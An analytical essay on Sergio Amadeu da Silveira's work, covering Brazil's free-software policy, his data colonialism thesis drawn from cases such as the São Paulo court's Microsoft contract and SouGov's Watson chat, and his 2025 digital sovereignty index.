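# Sergio Amadeu da Silveira on data colonialism, digital sovereignty and AI regulation in Brazil

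## From free software to the politics of data, 2003 to 2018

Sergio Amadeu da Silveira, born in São Paulo in 1961, is a Brazilian political scientist at the Federal University of ABC (UFABC), a public university in the industrial towns outside São Paulo. For more than twenty years he has campaigned over who controls the technology that Brazilians use. In the 2000s he promoted free software, whose code anyone may run, study, change and share. He later targeted Big Tech, the largest US technology companies, chiefly Alphabet (Google's owner), Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. He now argues that Brazil has become a digital colony, which exports its people's data, rents foreign computing and loses the ability to build its own technology. He was already making much of that argument in 2003, when the foreign product at issue was Microsoft Windows.

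Silveira took a first degree in social sciences at the University of São Paulo, then a master's (2000) and a doctorate (2005) in political science. His master's thesis, listed in his *Curriculum Vitae* (Silveira, 2010) as "Power in cyberspace", dealt with the nation-state and control of the internet. He ran the city of São Paulo's e-government office from February 2001 to January 2003. From February 2003 to September 2005 he was president of the National Institute of Information Technology (ITI), a federal agency under the president's chief of staff. He joined UFABC in 2010 and leads a research group there, the Free Technologies Laboratory (LabLivre), whose members wrote the 2021 collection *Colonialismo de dados*, introduced by Cassino, Souza and Silveira. He also hosts the podcast Tecnopolítica. He has twice sat on the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), where government, companies,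 academics and civil society set guidelines for the internet in Brazil. *Colonialismo tecnológico ou como podemos resistir ao novo eugenismo digital* (Padilha and Facioli, 2020), a long interview with him, dates those terms to 2003–2005 and 2017 to May 2020.

### The case for free software

Programmers write software as source code, which a trained person can read and a machine translates into instructions for the computer. A company selling proprietary software normally keeps the source code to itself and sells permission to run the translated version. Free software comes with its source code and four freedoms: to use it, copy it, modify it and pass it on. "Free" refers to liberty, though there is usually no licence fee either. Silveira's short 2004 book *Software livre* borrowed a comparison from Richard Stallman, the American programmer who founded the Free Software Foundation and was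 then its president. Stallman compared a program to a recipe, and a proprietary program to a cake sold without its recipe. Silveira added that someone who "buys" a proprietary program is like a tenant, who may not knock down walls as the owner of a house may.

The comparisons rest on the economic point that you can give away a program and still have it, unlike a watch. Silveira thought that a country short of money and technology had the most to gain from such sharing. He gave the Brazilian government five reasons to act on this.

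The reason that drew most attention was money. Silveira assumed 30 computers in each of 100,000 public schools, or 3 million machines, and US$100 per machine for an operating system and office programs. That comes to US$300 million about every two years, much of it leaving the country as royalties. The sum is correct, but it covers only licences. Training, support and converting old files also cost money, and switching systems adds to those costs. Microsoft's national technology director, Nabuco Barcelos, told a conference in 2004 that licences made up only 4% of the value of a solution, the journalist Pedro Cadina reported in *Microsoft*. Barcelos had an interest in giving a low figure, and 4% looks much too low for a cheap school computer.

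The savings figures from real projects all come from supporters of the policy. Silveira quoted Mário Teza, an organiser of the movement, who put the cost of computerising 3,100 schools in the state of Rio Grande do Sul at R$47 million with free software and R$87 million without it. Serpro, the federal government's data-processing company, claimed that free software saved the government R$380 million between 2003 and 2008, and *La efectividad de las iniciativas del gobierno brasileño para software libre* (Gomes da Silva Lisboa and Zazula Beatriz, 2022) repeats that figure. Some saving seems very likely, but its size is unknown.

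Dependence on a single supplier is, to my mind's eye of any procurement officer, the more durable worry.

Only the owner of closed code can repair or extend it, so a ministry that depends on a closed program must accept the owner's prices. Silveira proposed that the state's contracts for new software require delivery of the source code, which the state would then publish under a free licence so that any competent firm could bid for the next job. Brazil's federal audit court, the Tribunal de Contas da União, shared the activists' concern, and in *Acórdão 2569/2018 Plenário* (2018) it examined the commercial practices of large software makers and the risks they posed to public buyers.

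The argument closest to his later work is that people who can read and change code learn from it, and some of them become makers of technology. His example was Marcelo Tosatti, a Brazilian who at 19 took charge of maintaining version 2.4 of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. One gifted teenager does not make an industry, however. Open code allows people to learn, but a country still needs people with the time and training to use it.

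His two remaining reasons were security and democracy. Outsiders can inspect open code for backdoors, while buyers of closed code have to trust the seller. Because software increasingly sets the rules of social life, much as law does, Silveira held that a few companies should not own its basic languages.

### Linux in government and the quarrel with Microsoft

He had already tried this in São Paulo. The city's telecentres, free public internet centres in poor districts, ran entirely on Linux and other free software. By early 2004, 106 of them were serving about 300,000 people. Sesc São Paulo (2005) put the savings on licences at about R$21 million a year. The Register (2005) credited the centres with making him mildly famous.

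In May 2003 President Lula's chief of staff, José Dirceu, announced that the federal government would prefer free software. Silveira coordinated the committee responsible for the policy. Webster (2003), in *Brazil Mandates Shift to Free Software News and Response*, relayed a press report of a plan to move 80% of computers in state bodies and companies to Linux within three years. A year later, according to IT World Canada, Silveira counted 4,000 to 5,000 migrated machines out of 300,000, under 2%, and hoped to reach half in another three years. He wanted to achieve this by persuasion. "We have never drawn up decrees, laws and prohibitions," he told Cadina, and he pointed to 58 public bodies that had joined the committee voluntarily.

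In March 2004 the magazine *Carta Capital* quoted Silveira comparing Microsoft's practice of offering Windows to state and city governments for social programmes with the methods of a drug dealer. Microsoft's Brazilian subsidiary filed a "demand for explanation" in court, a first step towards a defamation suit, under a press law dating from the military dictatorship. Silveira refused to answer. An online petition in his support gathered more than 8,000 signatures, and Stallman and the Stanford law professor Lawrence Lessig backed him. Microsoft then said that it was "not suing anyone". IT World Canada dates the article to 17 March and the filing to 7 June, while Cadina gives 30 March and 14 May. The earlier article date fits better with the three-month limit for a lawsuit, which the ITI's lawyers said ran out on 17 June.

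*A legal attack in Brazil* (2004), from the Linux news site LWN, described both the remark and the reaction as "over the top". It also recalled that Bill Gates had said in 1998 that people who copied Microsoft's software illegally would get "sort of addicted", and that the company would find a way to collect later. Silveira argued much the same about donated licences. Teachers learn on the donated software and teach it to their pupils, and the pharmacy and the bakery in a small town then buy the only software anyone there knows. This is a serious argument about how a supplier becomes unavoidable, though the insult somewhat distracted from it.

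In May of that year, Brazil's competition authority cleared Microsoft of obstructing a Brazilian maker of personal-finance software, as the company announced (Microsoft, 2004). In August, the authority ruled against the way Microsoft sold licences in Brasília, a decision the company acknowledged in a separate statement (Microsoft, 2004).

The next contest was over PC Conectado ("Connected PC"), a federal plan to subsidise cheap computers for households, schools and small firms. *PC Conectado du libre pour le peuple*, on the French site LinuxFr, gave a price of about R$1,400 (some €500), payable over 24 months. Microsoft offered a discount on Windows XP Starter Edition, which ran only three programs at a time (Clendenning, 2005, *Low-Cost Windows Launched in Brazil*). The government turned the offer down after Walter Bender of the MIT Media Lab advised that good free software would serve buyers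 better than a restricted proprietary version. Silveira said the programme would be viable only with free software.

A longer-lived project was the Brazilian Public Software Portal, where public bodies published programs for others to reuse. One was CACIC, a tool from the social-security data company Dataprev that lists the machines and programs on a network. In January 2011 Silveira (2011) welcomed a new planning-ministry rule that made free software the basis of this public software. He also complained that on the same day the culture minister had removed the Creative Commons licence, which permits sharing, from her ministry's website. The two decisions suggest that the governing party was divided.

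### The reversal after 2016

Congress removed President Dilma Rousseff in 2016, and her vice-president, Michel Temer, took over. That November the planning ministry finished asking federal bodies whether they wanted Microsoft products. Of the 48 that replied, 20 said yes, and most of those wanted the Office programs, according to Brasil de Fato's *Gobierno Temer contraria política de software libre y compra productos de Microsoft* (2020). The ministry said its free-software policy still stood and that it was only renewing and extending existing licences, in a process begun in May 2015.

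The start date matters because Rousseff was still president. But later events make the assurance about policy hard to believe. Gomes da Silva Lisboa and Zazula Beatriz report that Serpro dropped Expresso, its own open email system, in 2017. In his last year in office, Temer revoked a 2013 decree requiring that federal software be open to audit. The government's free-software website went offline. The Brazilian community magazine of LibreOffice, a free alternative to Office, had already concluded that the state abandoned free software for good in 2016.

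Silveira blamed the purchase on lobbying. He told Brasil de Fato that sellers of proprietary software lobby officials whenever a large purchase comes up, and that they had been gaining ground under earlier governments too. He also faulted Rousseff's government for neglecting security even after Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, revealed in 2013 that the United States had spied on her. In October 2016, Microsoft had opened a "transparency centre" in Brasília where officials could view its code. The speaker of the lower house and the technology minister attended the opening, and the company said the centre had no commercial purpose. The timing suggests that lobbying may have played a part, but it doesn't show that lobbying decided the purchase. Staff who had used Office for years may simply have asked for more of it, as one would expect from Silveira's own account of how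 schools create captive customers.

The policy also had a weak legal basis. A 1999 bill to give free software preference in federal purchasing never became law, and the lower house shelved it in 2019. Gomes da Silva Lisboa and Zazula Beatriz point out that support therefore depended on sympathetic administrators. Silveira was proud of the voluntary approach in 2004, but it meant that a hostile government could drop the policy without having to repeal much.

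The state had also developed little free software. Serpro reported producing 840 free programs between 2003 and 2018, but Gomes da Silva Lisboa and Zazula Beatriz found only four with open code and a suitable licence. They also questioned 167 federal institutions between 2018 and 2020. Only 14 had developed any free software, and of the 1,019 programs that the institutions listed as free, 264 were not. Free programs remained in wide use, so claims that they had died out were premature. But the findings weaken Silveira's argument about knowledge, because many offices ran open code but few wrote any. Birkinbine (2016), in *Free Software as Public Service in Brazil*, added that nobody had set up measures to judge whether the government's projects worked.

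Brazilian software companies had a different complaint. In 2011 their association, ABES, argued that the free-software model produced no significant innovation without public money and paid workers less. Gomes da Silva Lisboa and Zazula Beatriz reply that ABES offered no data and counted Microsoft, Google and Amazon among its members. That is fair, but it doesn't answer the objection of local firms that lived by selling their own programs. *Por que o governo brasileiro não dá preferência ao software nacional*, published in Brasil Engenharia, argued on their behalf that the state was deepening the country's "technological colonisation" by preferring free software and hired labour over Brazilian products, nearly the same words Silveira uses to argue for the opposite policy.

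### From code to data

The computer scientist Silvio Meira, whom Gomes da Silva Lisboa and Zazula Beatriz quote, said in 2020 that free software had won and, at the same time, disappeared. Google, Amazon and Facebook built their services on it and run them in the cloud, where customers rent storage and computing in a provider's data centres over a network. Someone using a program on Google's machines never receives a copy, so the freedom to study and change it is of little use. Serpro went on to resell cloud services from Amazon and Huawei.

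Silveira's books reflect the change. *Tudo sobre tod@s* ("Everything about everyone", 2017) is about the market in personal data, and *Democracia e os códigos invisíveis* ("Democracy and the invisible codes", 2019) is about how algorithms affect politics. Central to both is datafication, the conversion of human activity into data that companies can store, analyse and sell. Silveira told Padilha and Facioli that internet firms turned to datafication after the crash of 2000, giving services away, collecting data on users, and selling advertisers access to ever narrower groups of them. He objects to calling data the new oil because data, unlike oil, have to be created by people. Officials invented the identity-card number, for example, and a company had to decide that a "like" was worth recording.

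His political worry is what he calls modulation, in which a platform influences people by controlling what they see, read and hear, without arguing for anything. He conceded that nobody could prove that platforms favoured extremists, because outsiders could not audit the algorithms. He also thought the claim that the data firm Cambridge Analytica won Donald Trump the presidency still needed proof. He gave up the hope, common among internet activists, that a network without a centre would be democratic by nature. In such a network, traffic, attention and surveillance can still concentrate in a few places.

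The Marco Civil, Brazil's internet law of 2014, requires network operators to treat all traffic alike and generally requires a court order before anyone can force the removal of content or identify a user. Silveira calls it the best internet law any country has passed, despite its gaps, and credits Snowden's revelations with getting it through Congress. He is less favorable to the LGPD, the general data protection law of 2018, which follows the European Union's model and governs how companies and public bodies collect, use and share personal data. In *Índice de soberania digital*, which proposes an index of digital sovereignty, Silveira and Xiong (2025) object that the LGPD lets banks and credit bureaus process and share credit information without people's prior consent, and add that it does not require anyone to keep Brazilians' data in Brazil.

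## The data colonialism argument, 2019 to 2023

In February 2019 the São Paulo state court, the largest in Brazil, announced that it would move its case files to Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft was to build a platform, with artificial intelligence services, for filing, storing and processing every lawsuit in the state. The contract was worth R$1.32 billion, and the court had held no tender. The court said that after five years its fixed annual spending on the case system would fall by 40%, and it would no longer have to pay to renew its own data centre.

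Silveira's main statement of the data colonialism thesis is "A hipótese do colonialismo de dados e o neoliberalismo" ("The data colonialism hypothesis and neoliberalism"), his chapter in the 2021 collection by Cassino and colleagues. The thesis is that mass extraction of data, above all from poorer countries, continues colonial appropriation in a new form. The chapter begins with the court's contract. The court's files included criminal cases, company disputes and cases about children. By his account, no news outlet, columnist or member of parliament objected to handing them to a US company with commercial and geopolitical interests in Brazil, and nobody asked how Brazilian firms and research centres might have benefited from the money.

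The National Council of Justice (CNJ), which supervises the courts, stopped the deal. A day after the announcement, its first order barred the court from taking any step towards the contract without permission (CNJ, 2019). The council's main reason in the end was that Brazil's courts were supposed to be moving to a single case system. Scodro (2023) recounts in *Políticas de informatização dos tribunais brasileiros* that a 2006 law had left each court free to develop its own software, but that in 2013 the council made PJe the official system.

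Silveira finds it curious that the protection of sensitive data was not the main issue. He is broadly right, though CNJ also mentioned data security in the vote that kept the contract suspended. According to minutes of the court's own technology committee (TJSP, 2019), two appeal judges who had joined as substitutes questioned the secrecy of the deal, the lack of competition and the real advantages of the new platform. Their questions were about procurement, whereas Silveira's complaint is that nobody saw the data as the issue.

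### Why officials buy and do not build

Silveira's explanation starts from coloniality, the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano's term for the hierarchies of power and knowledge that outlast formal colonial rule. Quijano traced them to the racial ranking of peoples that came with European expansion. Brazil has been independent for two centuries, but Silveira thinks its officials still assume that serious technology comes from rich countries. In his view, they never consider local engineers ready, so they believe every problem requires a foreign company.

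Neoliberalism turns this assumption into a rule for spending money. Silveira uses the word to mean a way of governing and thinking that puts markets and firms above everything else. A neoliberal official hands as much work as possible to private companies and buys the best product at the lowest price, wherever it was made. Silveira calls this David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage on steroids. Ricardo, the nineteenth-century economist, held that countries gain by specialising in what they do relatively well and trading for the rest, which for Brazil would mean selling farm products and buying software.

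Silveira (2021), in *Inteligência artificial baseada em dados e as operações do capital*, admits that buying the cheapest and best technology is the most reasonable choice, even though it does the most to destroy the chance of inventing that technology locally. The office that buys it saves money, but the country loses later because its engineers never got the work.

Technical alienation, using technology without understanding how it works or being able to change it, keeps people from noticing. Silveira takes the term from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon and adds that the ignorance is active, in that people also believe they don't need to know. When Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, visited the São Paulo court before the signing, he said that technology is a means and not an end. Silveira thinks this belief makes buyers indifferent to who controls the technology.

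He lists four matters that these habits turn into "non-questions":

1. Are the platforms neutral? He replies that people at Google and Facebook decide what their algorithms rank first, and that Edward Snowden showed US technology companies cooperating with their government's spying.
2. Do contracts give enough protection? He points to Volkswagen's emissions fraud and to Google's Street View cars, which secretly collected passwords and emails from home Wi-Fi networks. He also expects the courts of a powerful country to favour its own companies.
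3. Does data collection affect rich and poor countries alike? He says that data and advertising money flow out of the periphery, and that France or the United States would hardly store its students' records in Brazil.
4. Could Brazil build its own systems? He thinks free software leaves an opening for this, but that the universities are too used to dependence to try.

The Volkswagen and Street View cases prove only that companies sometimes cheat, and a Brazilian company might cheat too. His thesis depends much more on the third and fourth points, because the effects would not be colonial if they were the same everywhere, and Brazil would lose little by buying if it could not build anything better.

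### University admissions, Cisco and the civil servants' chat

The Unified Selection System (SiSU) allocates places at public universities according to marks in the national school-leaving exam. In early 2020 the education ministry moved it to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Silveira reports official figures of 1.8 million students, 3.5 million applications, 210,000 simultaneous users and 7,000 applications a minute. The expected saving, which seems not to have been independently checked, was about R$22 million over five years, or roughly R$2.40 per student per year.

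He weighs this against the loss of control over the applicants' records, which include family income, welfare payments, exam marks, declared colour and disabilities. He also counts as losses the computing centre that the ministry did not build and the experience that ministry staff and the universities would have gained by running it and developing AI tools with the data. He puts no price on any of these losses. He thinks the records probably went to servers in the United States, but he gives no evidence that they did, or that Microsoft used them for anything except running SiSU.

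The ministry's argument about idle capacity was better than its argument about savings. SiSU is very busy for 12 days a year, so machines bought for it would stand idle the rest of the time. Silveira (2020) replied that the ministry could have used the idle capacity for the universities' own databases. He cited the project Educação Vigiada ("Education under surveillance"), which found that 70% of public universities and state education departments kept a considerable part of their data with companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. His suggestion is good, but the universities would still need their databases during the 12 busy days. Sharing would work only if other jobs could wait, or if the public data centre were so large that SiSU was a small part of its load.

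On 27 May 2020 the science ministry signed an agreement with Cisco, the US maker of network equipment, to develop an "intelligent digital platform" that would help the government monitor, manage and design public policies. Silveira complained that the ministry had consulted no universities or specialists. He also warned that a US law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, obliges equipment makers to build in access for US intelligence agencies, though judging by its title the law is about police work. The agreement shows that the government turned to a US company for help, but it is weak evidence that data left Brazil, since Silveira does not say what data Cisco received.

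SouGov is the best of his cases. About a million federal employees and pensioners use the app to check their pay, book holidays and ask for leave. Its chat service ran on IBM's Watson. Under the terms of use that Silveira quotes, IBM could store what people typed, possibly abroad, for 30 days so that the software could learn from it, and would then delete it. He noticed that deletion would not undo the learning, because a machine-learning system extracts patterns from its data and those patterns stay in the model after the data are deleted. The model belongs to IBM, so if Brazil changed supplier it would have to train another from scratch.

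Here the government's own document supports the claim that Brazilians' data train a foreign company's product, which Silveira could only suspect in the case of SiSU. The document does not show whether IBM used the improvements for other customers. But the government was clearly giving away something it could have kept, and it seems to have treated this as a technical detail.

### Colonialism or imperialism?

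Silveira took the term "data colonialism" from Nick Couldry, of the London School of Economics, and Ulises Mejias, whose book *The Costs of Connection* appeared in 2019. According to Alves and Morato, in *Entrevista com Nick Couldry*, the two also founded Tierra Común, a network that campaigns against data colonialism, with Paola Ricaurte. Couldry and Mejias hold that the old colonisers took natural resources and labour, and that companies now take human life itself by turning it into data. This happens everywhere, in Berlin as much as in Recife.

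That last part drew what Silveira called a "strong objection". Companies may collect data in the same way in Germany and Brazil, but the profits and skills end up in a few rich countries. He writes that data always flow from south to north. This is too strong, since he also quotes a French government report, led by the mathematician Cédric Villani, which warned that France and Europe were already "cybercolonies" of the United States and China in many respects. He answers that Europe is still far better placed than South America or Africa. This is surely true, but it makes colonial status a matter of degree.

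Silveira finds Michael Kwet's "digital colonialism" more comprehensive. Kwet, who writes about South Africa, defines it as the use of digital technology to dominate another nation politically, economically and socially. It covers software, networks and data centres as well as data. Silveira has good reason to prefer it, since a country with plenty of data but no machines to process it could do little with it.

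Shoshana Zuboff uses the term "surveillance capitalism" to describe companies claiming human experience as free raw material for predicting and selling behaviour. Silveira accepts the description but not the name, because he thinks capitalism still depends on extracting surplus value from work, the part of what workers produce that their employers keep. He also thinks the name leaves out geography. In 2020 he preferred to speak of wealth concentrating in companies based in a few countries, under a neoliberalism that had become "neocolonial".

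The concept of "platform imperialism" comes from the Korean communication scholar Dal Yong Jin. It builds on Lenin's account of monopolies that export capital and divide the world, with the help of local elites who buy expensive imports and hold back local industry. In *Neocolonialismo ou imperialismo de dados?*, Silveira credits the concept with accounting for the power of states as well as companies. It can also be applied to China, which Jin himself left out. In 2018 the Chinese company Didi Chuxing bought the Brazilian taxi app 99, which had 14 million users and more than 300,000 registered drivers. That purchase would be hard to explain with a theory that included only US colonisers.

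As Silveira acknowledges, all these ideas draw partly on dependency theory, the Latin American school which held that poor countries stay poor because of the terms on which they deal with rich ones. He adds that a country can now export data on its people's behaviour as a raw material and buy it back as a finished service.

Silveira does not choose between neocolonialism and imperialism, the alternatives in the title of that later chapter. He says it is still controversial whether any of the labels fits the facts in Latin America, and he calls his conclusion provisional. He writes that to establish a planetary data colonialism, someone would have to show that its effects are the same in all societies and identify the coloniser. He was less cautious in his preface to *Colonialismo digital* by Faustino and Lippold (2023), where he endorsed "digital colonialism" as a literal description. By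 his own reasoning, "digital colonialism" combined with Jin's attention to states would probably serve him best.

### Does the word fit?

Colonial powers conquered territory and forced people to work, whereas Microsoft signed contracts. Silveira agrees in the preface that historical colonialism no longer exists, and says that the violence of data colonialism is often subtle. His colleague Débora Machado, who wrote another chapter in the 2021 collection, argues that data colonialism does not need physical violence because people who refuse to produce data are excluded. She also cites four similarities to historical colonialism that Couldry and Mejias identify: the taking of resources, unequal relations that make this possible, unequal shares of the proceeds, and a view of the world that makes it all seem natural.

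The likenesses are real, but they would fit many kinds of unequal trade. The colonial comparison also fits poorly with Silveira's own opening case, in which a Brazilian public body cancelled the largest contract he discusses. Colonies could not usually do this. He might answer that the ruling class cooperates of its own accord, and he did write in 2020 that the colonised were behaving as the coloniser expected. But no contract could be evidence against that answer, because officials who accept Microsoft would count as colonised and those who refuse would count as resisting colonisation.

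Faustino and Lippold offer a stronger defence. They point out that software needs hardware, and that hardware needs gold from Indigenous land in Brazil, coltan from Congo and lithium from Bolivia. Illegal gold mining has caused deaths among the Yanomami people. Much of this resembles the violence of older colonialism, but it comes from supplying metals rather than collecting data.

The same two writers also criticize their own side. Following Frantz Fanon, the Martinican psychiatrist who joined Algeria's war of independence, they insist that there is no colonialism without racism, and they call the data colonialism literature's silence on racism deafening. The criticism applies only partly to Silveira. His definition of coloniality includes racial ranking, and he borrows the term "epistemicide", the discrediting of what oppressed people know, from the Black Brazilian philosopher Sueli Carneiro.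 His preface discusses the racism that AI systems learn from biased data. But he hardly uses race to explain the cases of the court, SiSU, Cisco and SouGov, where he presents Brazilians in general as the losers.

Vinícius Sousa de Oliveira, writing as an undergraduate at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, makes a Marxist objection in *Contribuições à crítica da hipótese do colonialismo de dados*. Oliveira criticises Couldry and Mejias and names Silveira among the Brazilians who have taken up their thesis. The objection follows Marx in holding that value comes from labour, so a record of someone's clicks is only potential raw material until paid workers turn it into a product. On this view, a theory that places the value in the data obscures those workers, from engineers in California to badly paid content moderators in poor countries.

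This criticism weakens Couldry and Mejias's argument more than Silveira's. He had already written in 2021 that capitalism still rests on surplus value, and Machado's chapter deals with the outsourcing of content moderation. Silveira sometimes writes as if extraction alone created value, but his main complaint doesn't depend on that claim. A country that exports raw material and imports the finished product would still be in the position that dependency theorists always complained of.

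Market concentration is a harder rival, since it might explain the same facts without mentioning colonies. Cloud computing is cheaper on a huge scale, so a few companies win everywhere, and the companies happen to be mostly American. Silveira stresses their size himself: the five Big Tech companies took in US$899 billion in 2019, a sum equal to 48.8% of Brazil's GDP. (The comparison exaggerates, because revenue includes what a company spends on other firms' products, and GDP does not count those twice.)

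The São Paulo case rather favours this rival explanation. In papers published by the legal news site ConJur (2023), the court told the council that it was already in "absolute dependence" on Softplan, the Brazilian supplier of its existing system, and had neither the source code nor the documentation. A defence of the Microsoft deal in Migalhas (2019), another legal site, argued that the court might own the new platform's code if the contract said so. It added that PJe could not meet the court's needs and that the old system would have to stay in use for paper files and criminal cases. The deal with an American company might therefore have ended the court's dependence on a Brazilian one. Silveira's earlier argument for free software fits this case much better than his argument about data colonialism.

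Concentration does not explain why Brazil's government so rarely tries anything else. Silveira notes that the national digital strategy of 2018 listed "developed agribusiness" and "an attractive consumer market" among the country's competitive advantages, but not its universities. In the preface he blames international consultancies for spreading such thinking, and traces the fashion for "digital transformation" to a 2011 text by the consultancy Capgemini and MIT. Rich countries are more suspicious. Britain banned the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G network over fears of spying, and Silveira asks whether the United States would let a French or German firm train its algorithms on the chats of American civil servants, which it probably would not. The colonial frame is most useful for explaining what officials fail to consider.

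Silveira told Padilha and Facioli that an unnamed businessman once said he was doubting the honesty of Google and Microsoft. Silveira replied that he was not, since trading on personal data was openly their business model. He added that free services cost these companies far less than they earn from the data. This is a fair account of Google, which makes most of its money from advertising, but it fits Microsoft's cloud business less well because customers pay money for the service.

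The case for the foreign cloud looks strong for SiSU, because the system worked under heavy load and R$22 million over five years would not go far towards building a national alternative. The case is less clear for the court. R$1.32 billion could have paid for a lot of Brazilian software, though nobody has shown that a Brazilian consortium would have delivered it. Silveira can't persuade buyers one at a time with his argument, because an office that refuses the cheaper service bears the full cost itself, while any gain in Brazilian know-how is spread across the country.

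## Digital sovereignty as a programme and a measurement, 2023 to 2026

Officials often defend contracts with foreign cloud providers by saying that the cloud is cheaper. Silveira (2023) conceded this but asked whether Brazil should still try to reverse its reliance on those providers over the medium and long term. He thought the country would remain a territory for extracting data unless the state acted. A national government can justify the extra cost more easily than a single ministry can, because much of the benefit stays in the country.

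His evidence is historical. Before the state built its steelworks, the Companhia Siderúrgica Nacional, part of the ruling class wanted to keep shipping ore to United States Steel and importing steel at ten times the price. His other example is the state oil company, Petrobras, which grew out of a popular campaign. Both projects succeeded, but the state's record is worse in computing, which is surely a closer precedent for a national cloud. Silveira and Xiong relate that SOX, a Brazilian operating system of the 1980s, failed partly because of fierce US opposition and partly because of the military's own mistakes in computer policy, and that a 2002 plan for a semiconductor industry fell short of expectations.

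### Sovereignty for states and for communities

Silveira uses "digital sovereignty" to mean the control a society and its state have over their digital infrastructure and technology. Data sovereignty is control over the data a population generates, including where companies and public bodies store and process it. A country that stores its records domestically, on machines only a foreign firm can run, has some data sovereignty but little digital sovereignty.

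The word "society" in the first definition extends sovereignty beyond the state. Silveira and Xiong compare digital sovereignty to food sovereignty, a term that the international peasant movement Via Campesina coined in 1996. It meant that communities should decide what to plant, eat and sell, regardless of what large food corporations wanted. Sovereignty in this sense is collective power over something people need to live, and a village can have it as well as a state. Silveira (2025), in *Soberania e tecnodiversidade*, mentions the homeless workers' movement MTST, which speaks of "popular sovereignty". By this definition, a government that moved all its citizens' data into the country to monitor them would not make them sovereign.

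The same text argues for technodiversity, an idea Silveira takes from the philosopher Yuk Hui, which holds that technology can develop along many culturally rooted paths rather than one universal path. Technologies carry the values and habits of the people who build them, so a country that only adopts other people's technology also adopts some of their aims. He thinks today's AI is geared towards ever more data and computing power, which he calls a dead end for energy and for civilisation. He prefers statistical models that work without enormous databases, and federated learning, which trains a shared model without gathering everyone's data in one place. He also wants low-impact data stores, free software and hardware, and community networks.

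He acknowledges that Western thinking spread through colonial violence as well as argument, so respectful dialogue between systems of knowledge may fail when a powerful state wants land or resources. He also acknowledges that such dialogue could slide into a relativism that excuses authoritarian rule. The more practical difficulty is that he describes no working system built along these lines. Google researchers coined the term "federated learning", which suggests that a technique can serve purposes quite different from those of its makers.

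### Sixteen scores

Silveira's co-author on the index, Jeff Xiong, works at East China Normal University in Shanghai. Their index, published in July 2025, covers four areas with four indicators each, and every indicator gets a level from 1 to 5:

1. Initial: the country has not yet treated independence in this field as a concern.
2. Aware: it has begun to discuss the matter and to act.
3. Developing: it has made progress but still depends heavily on others.
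4. Competent: it could move quickly to full independence if it had to.
5. Independent: it depends little or not at all on others.

| Area | Brazil's scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Data protection law 3; storage at home 1; cross-border transfers 1; data as capital and its distribution 1 | 1.5 |
| Infrastructure | Basic hardware 2; basic software 1; application software 2; information security 3 | 2.0 |
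| Governance | Making digital law 3; enforcing it 3; leadership in technology 2; leadership in rules of conduct 2 | 2.5 |
| Capacity | Frontier research 2; university training 3; industrial engineering 3; fit with national development strategy 2 | 2.5 |

The means are simple arithmetic on the authors' scores, and the same arithmetic gives 2.125 overall. No indicator reaches 4.

Many of the scores look reasonable. Brazil has no chip fabrication plants, and only 24.8% of the software in its market in 2023 was developed there. It has one of the 359 voting members of the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets the web's technical standards. The score of 3 for enforcement rests largely on the Supreme Court, which blocked the social network X in 2024 until its owner, Elon Musk, backed down. The score of 3 for training reflects 238,000 graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics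 in 2020, more than in France or Germany, though many may leave the country.

Basic software means operating systems, databases, cloud platforms and middleware (programs that connect other programs). Silveira and Xiong describe its decline in Brazil. Ginga, middleware for digital television from two Brazilian universities, followed SOX but lost relevance as the internet grew. Federal support for free software ended after 2016. The Brazilian firm Locaweb hosted about 20% of the country's internet in 2019, but its share then fell, and Amazon, Microsoft and Huawei came to dominate the market for rented cloud infrastructure.

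Google hosts email for 114 of Brazil's 154 public universities (74%), and Microsoft hosts it for another 26. Silveira (2025) adds that between 2018 and 2022 RNP, the state's research network, advised public universities to keep their data with Big Tech's cloud providers. The authors conclude that Brazil has dropped from level 2 to level 1, because they see no recent policy or debate about basic software.

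That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their own scale. Level 1 is for countries that have not yet treated the matter as a concern, but it had been a concern in Brazil for forty years. As recently as 2022, about 600 researchers and activists had signed an open letter on digital sovereignty, which Silveira himself publicised.

The score for cross-border transfers is odder still. The LGPD allows personal data to leave Brazil if the destination country has adequate protection, or if the company holding the data accepts safeguards such as standard contract clauses. Silveira and Xiong say that the existence of this law might have earned a level between 2 and 3, but they give it a 1 because they consider the rules so permissive. They blame this on the political weight of finance and Big Tech, and on the weakness of the left on technology. But they also call the LGPD permissive under "data protection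 law", where they still give it a 3. The European Union also uses adequacy decisions and standard clauses, so applying the same standard strictly would mean marking Europe down too.

The score of 1 for domestic data storage seems to overlook a rule that merits at least an "aware" rating. Silveira wrote in August 2025 that Brazil does not require even government data to stay in the country. Esther Dweck, the minister responsible for public management, gives a different account in an interview summarised by Nassif (2026) in *Exclusivo*. A 2023 ordinance told federal bodies to move sensitive or classified data out of public clouds and have Brazilian state companies host it.

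The two authors assigned all sixteen scores by their own judgement and offer some as hypotheses. They used no independent raters and weighted all the scores equally, so a seat on a standards committee counts as much as the country's whole supply of chips. At least one of their supporting figures must be wrong. They report that Brazil ranked 27th in electrical engineering patents in 2022, with 27,537 of some 610,000. That is about 4.5% of the total, and 26 other countries cannot each have received more.

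The general verdict still holds, because changing the three doubtful 1s to 2s would raise the overall mean only to 2.31. The index is much less useful for measuring progress, because its lower levels are based on how much a government worries about a problem and its upper levels on what the country can do.

Serpro, the federal data-processing company, now has its own scale. Queiroz (2026), in *Governo troca autossuficiência por controle de dependências na Nuvem Brasileira*, reports that it uses 15 criteria and gives 30% of the weight to data, 40% to operation and 30% to technology. These weights are also a judgement, but Serpro plans a disconnection test whose result people could agree on even if they disagree about politics. Engineers would install a cloud platform in a laboratory, cut its link to the outside world and check whether logins, storage, backups and administration still work.

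The index is also hard to reconcile with technodiversity. The United States scores highest and China scores well on every indicator, yet these two countries have gone furthest with the enormous data centres Silveira calls a dead end. None of the sixteen indicators measures community control or whether a country's technology differs from other countries'.

### Does China reduce the dependence or move it?

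Silveira and Xiong recommend deeper cooperation with China to strengthen Brazil's research and engineering and reduce the country's dependence on US infrastructure. They point out that China's digital industry was less developed than Brazil's in the 1980s and caught up over three decades by promoting national companies and training engineers. They recommend that Brazil do the same in the long run, through more education and through state companies able to carry out a development strategy.

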